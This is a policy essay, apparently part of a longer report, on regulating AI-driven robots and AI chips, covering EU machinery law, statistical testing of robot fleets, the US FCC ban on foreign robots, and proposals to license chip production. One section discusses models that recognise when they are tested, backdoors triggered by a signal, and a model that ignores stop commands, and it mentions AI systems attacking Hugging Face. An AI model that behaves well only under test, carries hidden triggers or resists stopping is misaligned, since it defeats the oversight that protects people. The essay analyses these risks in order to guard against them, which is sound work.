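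Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves AI safety components without binding AI-specific rules until then. In its example, a forklift's AI should brake for pedestrians but fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. EUROGIP replies that the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements still apply, and that makers may use the AI Act's standards in the meantime. But Social Europe points out that these standards are voluntary, so makers can decline to use them.

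For about eighteen months, therefore, an outside body will have to assess a safety component that learns, but the law will not specify in any detail what the body should require of the training data or the logs. This is less alarming than having no assessment. A careful assessor would ask about both anyway, but it would be hard to challenge one that didn't.

### How many hours without a failure are enough

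Even if a robot passes every test and a fleet of them then runs for n hours without a dangerous failure, the true failure rate could still be above zero. The larger n is, the lower that rate can plausibly be assumed to be.

If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of r per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn). After n hours without a dangerous failure, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate for which this probability is below 5%. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n. Showing that dangerous failures happen less than once per million hours therefore takes 3 million hours without one, or 125 days for a thousand robots running day and night. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same fleet would need about 198 days in total.

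A dangerous failure rate that is very low for one robot can still produce frequent failures in a large fleet. At one failure every million hours, a single robot would average 114 years of operation between failures, but Amazon's million robots would have one failure an hour if they all ran continuously. Reducing that to one a year would require a rate about 8,760 times lower, and a test fleet of 1,000 robots would have to run for 3,000 years without a failure to demonstrate it. Some failures would injure nobody, and most robots do not run all day, but accounting for this would not shorten the test enough to make it practical.

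The calculation also holds only if the test resembles real use. After three million hours of testing in a tidy hall, a regulator would still know little about how a robot behaves in a hallway with a toddler and a wet floor. Developers can create rare situations much faster in simulation than in a test hall, and a good regime would require them to do so. But a simulation includes only the situations that somebody thought of, and its physics is approximate.

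Much of the evidence therefore has to come from units already sold. An authority could license sales in batches. After 1,000 robots had completed their 125 days, it might allow 10,000 more to be sold. These would collect 30 million hours in the next 125 days and, if none failed, lower the bound to one failure per 10 million hours. Batch licensing would make customers part of the experiment, but so does letting a maker sell as many units as it can from the first day, which exposes all of its customers to a flaw at once.

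Monitoring of robots in service has to record operating hours as well as accidents. Schneier and Ottenheimer cite 41 recorded deaths from workplace robots in the United States between 1992 and 2017. Without operating hours, no one can turn that count into a failure rate or tell whether robots became safer. Each unit also needs a log of what its sensors detected and what the model did, so that investigators can settle questions like the one left open in the forklift example. Airlines are the example to follow, because investigators examine every crash closely and their findings lead to new procedures.

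### New software after the test

A software update can make all of this evidence outdated. Hours collected with the old version count for the new one only if the change doesn't affect safety, which is hard to establish for a learned model. For example, retraining the model to grip cups better may also change how the robot moves near a person's face.

If a maker with 1,000 robots in the field updates the model every 30 days, each version accumulates at most 720,000 hours of operation. Even with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4 per million hours, and running the robots for more years does not lower it. The maker could update less often, try each version on a larger fleet, or keep the safety functions in a separate controller that the updates do not change. The last option is probably the most practical, since a cautious engineer would design the robot this way regardless.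 However, it works only for hazards that a simple controller can recognise, such as excessive speed or force, and would not stop a robot from giving somebody the wrong medicine.

The Machinery Regulation deals with changes after sale as "substantial modifications". Baker McKenzie (2025), a law firm, explains that people who modify a machine will have to assess the risk. But the definition covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, so it is poorly suited to a manufacturer's own monthly updates. A testing law for AI units would need to require a short standard test for every new version and a full test when the model that controls movement changes.

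Urgent security fixes need an exception. If an attacker has found a way into a fleet, waiting three months for a retest would leave the robots open to hijacking. The maker could install the fix at once and complete the test afterwards, provided it could restore the old version.

### Models that recognise a test

Passing a test doesn't show that a machine is safe in use if it behaves differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution only then. Engineers programmed this deliberately, but an AI model might learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it.

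Language models can already tell, to some extent, when they are being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, while a simple human baseline scored 0.92. Both the models and the people did better with records of AI agents carrying out tasks than with ordinary chats.

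The experiment used text rather than robots, and a model that recognises a test does not necessarily cheat in it. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well be better at recognising tests. A robot in a laboratory would have plenty of clues that it was being tested, such as markers on the floor and dummies instead of people. If its model behaved well only in laboratories, more test hours would not help, because the 3/n bound would apply only to the robot's behaviour there.

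Tests could also miss sabotage. Security experts cited by Manufacturing Today (2026) warn that attackers could corrupt the data or training of a robot's model and cause erratic movements. An attacker might make the fault appear only after a particular signal, which a tester would be very unlikely to find by chance.

Testers can make it harder for a model to recognize a test by replaying sensor recordings from homes and warehouses and by testing units without notice at a customer's site. They can also compare laboratory logs with logs from service, and a large difference would be a reason to stop sales. These methods should catch a model that behaves worse in everyday use than in tests. They would not catch one that behaved well everywhere until a rare opportunity came up, and no pre-sale test could rule that out.

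### Why nobody can test a bare chip for dangerous AI

A laboratory can measure an AI chip's speed and memory, check it for manufacturing faults and look for hidden functions in its circuits, but these tests don't show which model somebody will run on it. The same chip can run a model that sorts parcels and later run one that writes malicious software, and the second model may not have existed when the laboratory tested the chip.

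A tester can examine a robot's body and model together, but the approval should lapse if the owner loads another model. Data-centre chips are not tied to a particular model, so testers have no fixed combination to examine. Regulators can control how many chips factories make, who receives them and perhaps what security features they contain, but certifying a chip as "safe" would be meaningless with respect to loss of control.

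### A public robot registry

Robohub's *Why we need a robot registry* (2020), a proposal from the industry association Silicon Valley Robotics, would require robots in public spaces to carry a licence plate identifying the robot and the organisation responsible for it. A database would list the robots' owners and operators. The association also proposed four other measures, including independent ethics boards and ombudspeople to liaise between the public and policymakers.

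A registry is a sensible idea because someone injured by a delivery robot needs to know whom to contact. It would also help with recalls. Adding just the software version and operating hours to each entry could solve part of the statistical problem, because the authority could then calculate the failure rate for each version and quickly see when an update had raised it.

However, requiring plates only for robots in public spaces would miss most of today's robots, which work in factories and warehouses. The authority could require those robots to be registered too, but without plates, since the companies using them already know who owns them. Privacy is a stronger objection. Burglars could use a public list to find households with an expensive robot, and hijackers could use a list of software versions to find units with a known weakness. Robots could instead be registered as cars are, with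 a number that anyone can read and an owner's record that only officials can open.

Criminals would not register their robots, and the plates would not hinder an AI that had taken over a registered fleet, although the authorities could at least use the register to find out how many units to switch off and where to look for them. The register would be most useful against ordinary accidents, and it is cheap enough to be worth having for that purpose.

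## Controlling the parts that robots are built from

Tests before sale can miss sabotage, so governments also try to control the parts. They can set rules for everyone who sells a type of part, such as motors or flight controllers, or they can ban parts from particular companies or countries.

Both approaches are awkward because motors, cameras and batteries also go into many other products. If a licensing law covered only motors "for robots", a supplier could sell the same motor for conveyor belts, and the buyer could then put it in a robot. Origin rules are awkward too, because a motor maker buys magnets, wire and chips from other firms, and someone has to decide how far back to trace them.

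The United States has tried several versions of these rules since December 2025 and is the best available example of how they work. All of them restrict foreign suppliers for national security reasons, and none is meant to prevent loss of control over AI.

### From named companies to whole categories

The main instrument is the Covered List, on which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) puts equipment judged to be a national security risk. Most electronic devices need FCC approval before anyone may import, market or sell them in the United States, and equipment on the list cannot get a new approval. A fact sheet from the FCC (2026) explains that the commission cannot add equipment on its own initiative and must comply when national security agencies send it a determination. The FCC listed robots on 28 July 2026, one day after the agencies sent their determination.

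The first entries, in March 2021, named Chinese companies such as Huawei and ZTE. On 22 December 2025 the FCC made the list much broader by adding all foreign-produced drones and all foreign-produced "critical components" for drones. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, the most detailed of the many law-firm analyses, describes the component entry as an open-ended list of eight categories, including motors, cameras and batteries. The drone rule therefore regulates parts by both type and origin. It applies only to new models. The FCC (2025) said owners could keep flying their drones and shops could keep selling models it had already approved.

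The government soon made exceptions. In January 2026 it exempted drones and components made in the US with mostly domestic content. Mondaq's *FCC Updates Covered List Based on DoW National Security Determination* says this exemption was originally due to end on 1 January 2027. The FCC's current list (2026) moves the end date to 2028 and also exempts toy drones, drones and parts on a military list of cleared products, and anything officials approve individually. A ban on foreign parts probably needs exceptions like these, because factories can't switch to domestic parts, such as motors, until someone makes them.

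The FCC has been tightening the rule in other ways. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it has proposed to stop the import and marketing of "military-grade" foreign drones and components that it had already approved. If the proposal is adopted, a maker could no longer rely on an earlier approval to keep a product on the market.

On 22 July 2026 the FCC adopted a rule that, according to National Law Review, closes the "component part loophole" by refusing approval to any new device with a "logic-bearing" hardware component from a company on the Covered List. "Logic-bearing" suggests chips and circuit boards rather than screws and casings. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* indicates that enforcement has begun. The rule seems to be the American measure best suited to preventing hijacking, because a saboteur needs a part that can process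 commands. But it covers only named companies, so a hostile government could supply the same chip through an unlisted firm.

### The legal definition of a robot

The listing of 28 July 2026 covers "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices". Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* reproduces the definition. An advanced robotic device is a mechanical mobile device, such as a humanoid, a four-legged robot or a self-driving warehouse vehicle, that meets all of these conditions:

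1. It is capable of locomotion, obstacle avoidance, navigation or movement on the ground.
2. It operates at a distance from a human operator or supervisor, in response to commands, sensor data or both.
3. It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (about 2 kg), including any ground or docking station.
4. It contains a sensor that can perceive its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second in either direction, and software that controls its autonomous navigation or movement, perception, data collection or remote command.

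The connection can be wired or wireless, including Bluetooth. The software can run on the robot or elsewhere, and the definition expressly includes AI model weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

The definition excludes six groups of machines:

- connected vehicles, whatever they weigh
- vehicles that run only on rails
- uncrewed aircraft, which have their own entry on the list
- uncrewed underwater vehicles
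- medical devices, including surgical robots and powered wheelchairs
- fixed robots for industrial or medical use, such as an arm bolted to a factory floor

Some of the "advanced" robotic devices that remain covered are fairly simple. The FCC has confirmed that robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers count if they meet the conditions. On 20 August it added that automated guided vehicles may count too, even those that only follow a fixed path around a warehouse, according to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026).

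The network condition makes sense as a protection against hijacking, since nobody can remotely take over a robot that has no connection. The exemption for fixed arms is harder to explain. Many of them are also on a network, and a hijacker who controlled the welding arms in a car plant could do far more damage than one who controlled its floor cleaners. Fixed arms may be exempt because American factories depend so heavily on imported ones.

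### Counting parts by their cost

The robot entry, unlike the drone entry, doesn't list any components. An imported actuator or battery remains legal when sold on its own. Foreign parts matter only through the definition of "foreign-produced", which the government borrowed from the Buy American Act, a law on federal purchasing. A robot counts as foreign-produced unless it is a "domestic end product". It must be manufactured in the United States, and its domestic components must make up more than 65% of the cost of all its components. From 2029 the threshold is 75%. (National Law Review gives 70% for 2029 and attributes it to FCC guidance, but Sidley and Crowell & Moring both take 75% from the purchasing regulation itself.)

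This partly solves the problem of shared parts. The rule counts a foreign motor against a robot that contains it, but doesn't affect the same motor in a washing machine. The robot maker has to add up its own parts list and certify the result, so inspectors don't have to guess what a supplier's motors are for.

Suppose a company assembles a robot in Ohio from $20,000 of parts, of which $12,000 are domestic. The domestic share is 12,000 / 20,000 = 60%, so the robot is legally foreign-produced, despite being assembled in Ohio, and a new model cannot get approval. With total parts costs unchanged, the company would need more than $13,000 of domestic parts, which means replacing just over $1,000 of foreign parts. The 2029 threshold would require more than $15,000. If its costs change, there are other ways to pass:

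| Change to the robot's parts | To exceed 65% | To exceed 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Replace foreign parts with domestic ones at the same price | More than $1,000 of foreign parts | More than $3,000 |
| Replace foreign parts with domestic ones at twice the price | More than about $741 of foreign parts | More than $2,400 |
| Keep the same foreign parts but pay less for them | A saving of more than about $1,538 | A saving of more than $4,000 |
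| Keep the foreign parts and spend more on domestic ones | More than about $2,857 extra | More than $12,000 extra |

Some of these results make little sense from a safety point of view. If the foreign suppliers cut their prices by a fifth, the robot would pass with exactly the same parts. It would also pass if the company added a $3,000 American casing. Expensive domestic parts help more than cheap ones because they raise the domestic share by more.

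A part's cost is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A robot with $20,000 of parts can contain almost $7,000 of foreign ones and still pass, which is enough for a foreign main computer and wireless module, the two parts a hijacker would most like to control. Another robot could have only American electronics and fail because its motors and battery come from abroad. The rule on logic-bearing components partly addresses this problem, but only for parts from listed companies.

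The test also treats parts from allies and adversaries the same. Sidley points out that the Pentagon's purchasing rules give credit for parts from certain treaty partners, while the test for robots counts only American parts. Harmonic Drive's precision gears from Japan therefore lower a robot's domestic share as much as Chinese gears of the same price. But a robot designed by a foreign company and produced in the United States may fall outside the ban, according to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters*. If the concern is sabotage, it seems odd to be stricter with a Japanese gear than with a Chinese design.

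The US Commerce Department based its earlier rule on connected vehicles on links to China or Russia rather than on cost, and phased it in by model year. Testing for those links matches the threat better, but someone must investigate who owns and controls each supplier, whereas cost can be calculated from invoices alone.

It is also unclear whether the component test applies to every robot. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* says the requirement is waived for commercially available off-the-shelf products. If that waiver carried over, a company could assemble a mass-market robot in the US entirely from Chinese parts and call it domestic. National Law Review, summarising the FCC's guidance, mentions no such waiver and says a device qualifies only if it exceeds 65%. Federal purchasing law also treats a product as off-the-shelf only if it already sells in substantial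 quantities, which would be hard to show for a new model awaiting approval. The Ohio company should probably assume it has to pass the cost test.

### Exemptions from the Department of War

A maker whose robot is on the Covered List can apply for a "conditional approval", which takes the robot off the list. Only the Department of War (the Pentagon) can grant one for robots. Applicants must disclose their owners, a full parts list and the country where the design and onboard software originated. They must also submit a plan for moving production to the United States, with figures for hiring, factory space and investment. A company officer must certify the application, and the company must then report on its progress every quarter. If it breaks the terms, it can lose the approval and be permanently barred from applying again. Applications close on 1 January 2028.

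According to Morrison Foerster, the department considers the product's security risk, the resilience of its supply chain and the applicant's commitment to American manufacturing. Only the security risk has much to do with whether the robot is safe. The firm thinks approval is highly unlikely for a company that relies heavily on Chinese suppliers, even if it promises to manufacture in America.

The first approval went to Husqvarna, a Swedish maker of robotic lawn mowers, on 9 September 2026. ANSCER Robotics, an Indian maker of warehouse robots, received the second on 18 September, according to Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers*. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) lists five more companies approved by late October: T-Robotics of South Korea and the American companies Matic Robots, Volley Automation,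 Vulcan Robotics and Haystack Robotics. Some approvals cover whole product families rather than single models. The robot approvals have no end date and last as long as the company keeps to its plan for American production and the products pass updated vetting.

Approving a whole family of robots is convenient for the maker but a weak security check, because a later model might have a different controller. A plan to hire 200 people in Texas doesn't make a robot harder to hack either. The disclosures could be more useful, because an investigator would want a parts list and the origin of the software after an attack. However, a robot that passes the 65% test needs no conditional approval, so its maker doesn't have to disclose this information.

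#### Security updates for banned models

Robots that the FCC approved before 28 July 2026 can stay on sale, but an approval covers a particular design, and many changes to the design need permission too. Under amendments from December 2025, equipment on the Covered List cannot use the normal procedure for minor changes. The FCC's aim was to protect Americans from hackable robots, but without special relief, Sidley notes, makers of older robots could not have issued even a routine security patch.

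The FCC avoided this by waiving the prohibition the same day. Its separate notice, FCC (2026), allows software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers until at least 1 January 2029. Consumer Reports warns that owners might stop receiving updates after that, although the government could extend the deadline. The waiver doesn't cover hardware changes, so a maker that discovered a faulty wireless module could patch its software but might not be able to replace the module. A law meant for safety would probably keep security fixes legal for as long as people use the robots.

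### The home robots that strangers could look through

The government's stated reasons are dependence on foreign suppliers and the risk of cyberattacks. According to the determination quoted in the FCC's notice, robots gather data that "malign actors" could use to spy on Americans, and attackers could "remotely commandeer the robots". The determination cites three incidents as evidence, which National Law Review summarises.

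In early 2026 someone discovered a flaw that gave remote access to thousands of foreign-made robots in homes around the world, reportedly as many as 7,000. An intruder could watch live video, listen through the microphones and see maps of the rooms. This is probably the incident described in SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*, in which Sammy Azdoufal, an independent engineer, found the flaw by accident while trying to steer a DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a PlayStation controller.

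The second incident involved a flaw, publicly reported in September 2025, in robots from Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoids and robot dogs. It let an attacker take over one robot and scan for others nearby, so the attack could have spread by itself. In April 2025, a report identified a possible pre-installed backdoor in foreign-made four-legged robots, which gave access to their cameras and full control of the machines.

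These incidents are good evidence that people can hijack robots in large numbers, but weaker evidence for a rule based on country of origin. The vacuum cleaner flaw looks like careless engineering, and an American company could make the same mistake. A man with a games controller found it without any government's help. The possible backdoor supports the government's argument better, because a test for ordinary flaws might miss a function that the maker had hidden.

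There is still a reasonable argument for treating origin as a risk in itself. *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots?*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the rule, notes that robots constantly sense their surroundings, take commands and updates over a network, and can move about and sometimes handle objects. A foreign supplier could exploit this, or withhold updates during a conflict. Fixing every known flaw wouldn't remove that power, because the supplier controls the next update. The essay also argues for acting before foreign robots become as embedded in homes and factories as foreign telecoms equipment became in communications networks.

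DJI and Autel, two Chinese manufacturers, objected to the drone listing mainly on the grounds that officials had released no information about how they reached their conclusion. In a statement reported in BizPac Review's *FCC bans all new models of foreign-made drones, cameras and other devices* (2025), DJI said the concerns about its data security were protectionism and not grounded in evidence. The robot determination does cite incidents that outsiders can look up, one of which seems to involve a DJI vacuum cleaner.

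The charge of protectionism is harder to dismiss, partly because the rule's supporters more or less agree with it. The Foundation for American Innovation calls the rule primarily a security measure but welcomes the "protected commercial market" it creates. Brendan Schulman, a policy executive at the American robot maker Boston Dynamics, praises it as support for both national security and the domestic robotics industry in a collection of supporters' statements published by the FCC. A rule can serve both purposes, but this one asks applicants how many square feet of factory they intend to build, which would hardly be necessary if security were its only aim.

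### Who can still sell robots in America

Chinese companies could lose the most. China shipped about 80% of the world's humanoid robots in 2025, according to an industry report cited in ASIS International's *In the Doghouse*. HotHardware's *US Slams Door On Chinese Humanoid Robots Over Spying Threats* reports analysts' estimates of nearly 85%. These global figures don't show how much Chinese makers sold in the United States. Humanoids are also a small part of robotics. Robot vacuums are a much bigger consumer market, and Consumer Reports says most of them are made overseas.

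The immediate effect is limited, since Unitree and others can keep selling models that already have approval, but it grows as those models age. A company that releases a new humanoid every year will soon be selling outdated machines in America, while the maker of a warehouse cart that hardly changes may not be affected for a while.

American start-ups benefit from weaker competition, but many of them buy parts abroad. By late October, seven makers had reportedly received exemptions from the rule, and four of them were American, though the rule's supporters had hoped it would help American robot makers. A large company can pay lawyers to trace each part and prepare an application, but this is a serious expense for a start-up with twenty employees, which can't launch its product in the meantime. According to *American-Made Robot Vacuums*, an article on the review site Vacuum Wars, the United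 States is good at software, design and final assembly but has trouble supplying many components at the scale of consumer electronics.

The Foundation for American Innovation suggests a compromise in which American companies could sell robots they assemble in the United States from parts made by secure allied suppliers, provided they have a credible plan to switch to domestic parts as these become available. This would fit the security argument better than the present test, because a gear from Japan poses a much smaller risk than one from a country the United States might fight. It would also prolong some dependence on allies.

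The restrictions also affect researchers. The law-firm alert *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* expects major effects on research institutions that import and test robots. The FCC has also proposed cutting the number of foreign-produced robots a company may import for research and development from 4,000 to 40. Forty is enough for most laboratories, but they may need time to adapt. It would also be a pity if the rule made it harder to take foreign robots apart and look for backdoors.

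Even the chipmaker Intel has needed relief, and the FCC gave it a one-year waiver to keep using and servicing certain automated guided vehicles in its American fabs, according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump picks trade talks over tariffs on robotics imports* (2026). The vehicles matter to chip production, and Intel apparently could not replace them quickly.

### Military purchases and the tariff inquiry

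The FCC's listing does not affect the federal government's purchase or use of robots. This gap is surprising in a national security rule, because a hijacked humanoid robot would be much more alarming on a military base than in a home.

The main provision of the proposed Guarding Unregulated AI Robots from Deployment Act, or GUARD Act, concerns where robots come from, not their AI. It would forbid the Pentagon to buy humanoid robots produced by foreign adversaries, including China. The House of Representatives passed it on 22 July 2026 as part of the annual defence bill, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). To make it law, the Senate must agree to the same text and the president must sign it.

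The GUARD Act's ban depends on who produced the robot, so the Pentagon could still buy a South Korean humanoid that fails the FCC's test. This approach fits the threat of sabotage more closely than the FCC's test does, but the act covers only humanoids. As Cleary Gottlieb describes it, the ban would not cover a Chinese robot dog or warehouse vehicle.

A separate Commerce Department investigation could affect far more products. The department opened it in September 2025 under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The investigation covered robotics and industrial machinery, including machine tools, laser cutters, industrial ovens, and parts and components, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says imported robotics pose national security risks*. Any restrictions that follow could therefore apply to fixed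 robot arms, which the FCC left out.

On 28 October 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026), a proclamation that accepted the finding of a threat but imposed no tariffs. He ordered officials to negotiate with trading partners and report back within 180 days, by about 26 April 2027. Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026) confirmed in mid-November that nothing had changed for importers. Depending on how the talks go, the president could later choose tariffs, quotas, fees or subsidies for American production.

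The restraint is understandable because a tariff on machine tools would raise costs for the companies that are supposed to bring robot production home. The Commerce Department found that the United States depends on imports for most types of robotics and machinery, and that it produces less than it needs while underusing its factories. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026) adds that the proclamation links these machines to about $7.1 trillion of manufactured goods. The government has already reduced some tariffs for this kind of reason. The Legal 500's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics And Industrial Machinery* (2026) mentions relief from steel and aluminium duties for certain industrial robots and components.

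A tariff would be a weak safety measure because it makes a part with a backdoor more expensive but leaves it on sale. An import quota is more like the production caps that some people propose for AI, but it would limit only foreign machines. American factories could still make as many as they liked, and the government would encourage them to.

### A domestic robot with a dangerous model

The American rules are a crude but somewhat useful defense against spying and sabotage by foreign suppliers. They keep some risky new machines out and discourage companies from relying on suppliers that could switch off their products. They might reduce dependence on China in the long run, if American suppliers appear. For now, they may also leave the United States with fewer and older robots.

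These rules do almost nothing about dangerous AI. The definition of a robot mentions model weights, but as Sidley observes, whether the ban applies depends entirely on where the hardware comes from. An American company could assemble a humanoid from 90% domestic parts, install a model that ignores commands to stop, and stay off the Covered List. It could also install a model trained in China, and adding up the cost of the parts would not reveal any problem with that model. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hearing Testimony* (2026) warns about this kind of dependence. It describes Chinese warehouses where robots work up to 17 hours a day just to collect training data, and argues that this data shapes how the resulting models behave and where they are vulnerable.

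An American parts list also would not stop an AI system from hijacking robots. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so through computers, and a system with those skills could probably also exploit a badly secured update server in California. The rules might even make hijacking easier if they led many American makers to use the same few domestic controllers, because one flaw would then expose all their fleets.

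The rules may even increase the risk of losing control of AI. Part of the case for limiting robots is that an AI without them still needs human workers. The Covered List temporarily reduces the supply of foreign robots, but its supporters want the protected market to produce a large American robot industry. If they succeed, the country could end up with more robots than it would have had otherwise, and the rules don't limit the number.

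A parts rule meant for safety would be based on what each part can do. To prevent hijacking, it would focus on the main computer, the network module and the update system, and it would apply to domestic makers too. The FCC has proposed requiring lists of a device's hardware and software components, which would be a useful start. Inspectors could compare the lists with robots taken from a warehouse, and owners could quickly find out which units contained a compromised part. Motors and casings would need little attention, so the rule would spare most suppliers that also serve other industries.

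To limit the number of robots, a regulator would have to control different parts, ones that every humanoid needs, few factories can make and few other products use. The best candidates are probably the precision screws and torque sensors that nobody can yet mass-produce. Licensing their makers would disrupt other industries less than licensing motor makers would. But designers would have a strong incentive to find an actuator that works without the controlled screw, and once they did, the regulator would have to find another part to control.

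## Licensing chip makers and approving each order

Substitutes are less of a problem with AI chips than with robot screws, because nobody trains a frontier model without AI chips and very few factories can make them. A government's rules for those factories could range from requiring a completed form to capping the number of chips they make each year.

The table runs from the mildest control to the strictest, and each one is hard to enforce without those above it.

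| Control | What officials would gain | What companies could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Register factories | A list of who makes AI chips, and where | Make any number of chips, of any design, for anyone |
| Inspect factories | A way to check the company's records against the production line | The same, as long as they report it honestly |
| Approve designs | A say in how fast chips are and what security features they contain | Make any number of approved chips |
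| Approve buyers and orders | Knowledge of where each chip goes, and a chance to refuse | Keep raising output, if enough buyers qualify |
| Cap total output | A limit on the number of new chips | Put more computing power into each chip |

### Where the proposals stand

Convergence Analysis' *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* considers one of the mildest options, a US requirement to register high-end AI chips and report their transfer. The government would know who held the chips but could not stop anyone from acquiring them.

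Plan A goes much further. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, launched it in July 2026 with the post *AI 2040*. In this scenario, the United States and China regulate AI together and delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, summarises the chip rules in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The two governments tell chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and both send auditors into the factories. The chips go to data centres that each country can inspect.

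Plan A has no cap on AI chips. A cap would conflict with the prosperity it promises, which depends on building far more of them. In the scenario, each citizen receives a yearly dividend tied to computing power, worth $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035.

The plan does allow for a limit on the production of phones and personal computers as a contingency, which Alexander explains in a second Astral Codex Ten post, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5–10% of the world's current phones and computers, which no government could do secretly. If consumer production were heading for about twice its current level, governments might need to impose a tradable cap on it or have consumer chips redesigned so that they could not train AI. At present growth rates, the need would arise in the mid-2030s.

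A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post prefers a variant with heavy restrictions on the supply of computing power and fewer attempts to stop progress in algorithms. The commenter thinks this could gain 15–30 years in many scenarios, but gives no calculation.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, has a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft's notes suggest monitoring memory production, processor fabrication and every later step up to server assembly. The authority would approve sales of AI chips within member countries unless it had a reason to refuse. Members could not sell the chips to anyone outside the treaty.

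MIRI's more detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would limit the size of training runs and track new chips, but let production continue. Members would give a technical body 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, even within one country, and wait for its approval.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) recommends refusing transfers out of the monitored system by default. It also recommends halting production at any fab whose output inspectors cannot track. The choice of default probably matters more than the amount of paperwork, because it determines whether buyers or the authority decides how many chips factories make. An authority that refuses by default could cap production in practice without announcing a number.

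An explicit cap appears in Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, also from MIRI. They list inspections that could hold a fab to a maximum number of chips or to authorised designs. They also rate how ready the technology is for five controls on manufacturing, and describe the ratings as preliminary:

| Control on manufacturing | Readiness |
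|---|---|
| Watch for the construction of new fabs | High |
| Shut down fabs in a way that others can verify | High |
| Restrict equipment and materials | Medium |
| Inspect working fabs | Medium |
| Check that new chips contain the required control mechanisms | Low |

"High" means that there are no technological hurdles, and "low" means that even working prototypes are missing. It is easier to verify that a fab has closed than that it is keeping to a limit, because a closed fab stops drawing power, whereas an inspector at a working fab has to notice if it makes 110,000 chips instead of 100,000. This is one reason the strictest policy, a full halt in production, recurs as a fallback. A quota for normal times appears only as an option on lists like this one and the earlier list by Sastry and colleagues, and none of the detailed plans is built around it.

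It is also unclear who would issue the licences. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists the Defense Production Act as potentially applicable to licensing AI hardware. This Korean War law lets the president influence domestic industry for national defence. It could give the US government some control over Nvidia's orders, but not directly over TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes shared export controls that would in effect require a licence from an international authority, but says such an agreement would be hard to protect against a country that later decided to break it.

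### Stricter rules for machines than for chips

MIRI's presumption of approval covers chips but not the machines that make them. According to the notes to the draft treaty, this is because an AI chip typically lasts only a few years, while a production line can make chips for many years. A country could join the treaty, import the machines legally, build its own chip industry and then withdraw.

Suppose a country imports 100,000 chips that last five years. If it leaves the treaty after two years, it can use them for another three. If it had instead imported a production line that makes 100,000 chips a year for 15 years, it could make another 1.3 million after leaving. These numbers are invented, but the gap would be large under most assumptions. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to build AI infrastructure if existing chips and the supply chain had been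 dismantled, so a country that kept a working fab would have a big head start.

A weakness of the argument is that the most advanced machines need spare parts and engineers from their suppliers, so a country that withdrew might not be able to keep its EUV machines running for 15 years. It could, however, stockpile parts before announcing its withdrawal.

Blocking sales of chipmaking machines is also less precise than blocking sales of chips. An EUV machine that makes AI processors can make phone processors too, so a country that wanted a fab for its phone industry could reasonably object. Blocking machines also wouldn't affect the chips that existing fabs make this year, so machine controls could only supplement a control on orders.

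### Which part to cap

An authority could cap processors, high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. A cap on processors would affect other buyers the most, because the four largest AI chip designers took only about 12% of advanced processors in 2025, compared with more than 90% of the memory and packaging.

These figures come from a model by Epoch AI, which estimated the supply of each component in a different way:

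- For processors, it divided TSMC's revenue from its advanced processes by estimated wafer prices, then scaled up for the roughly 10% of the market that TSMC lacks. This gave 3.2–3.5 million wafers.
- For memory, it used public estimates by Micron that the whole market was worth $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.
- For packaging, where TSMC publishes no capacity figures, it relied on industry estimates of 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 a year later, and assumed steady growth in between.

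Epoch AI then estimated how much of each component the designers' chips needed, running the calculation many times with different plausible values and reporting the median. A legal cap would need more exact figures from the factories' own records, but the gap between 12% and 90% is wide enough that fairly large errors would not close it.

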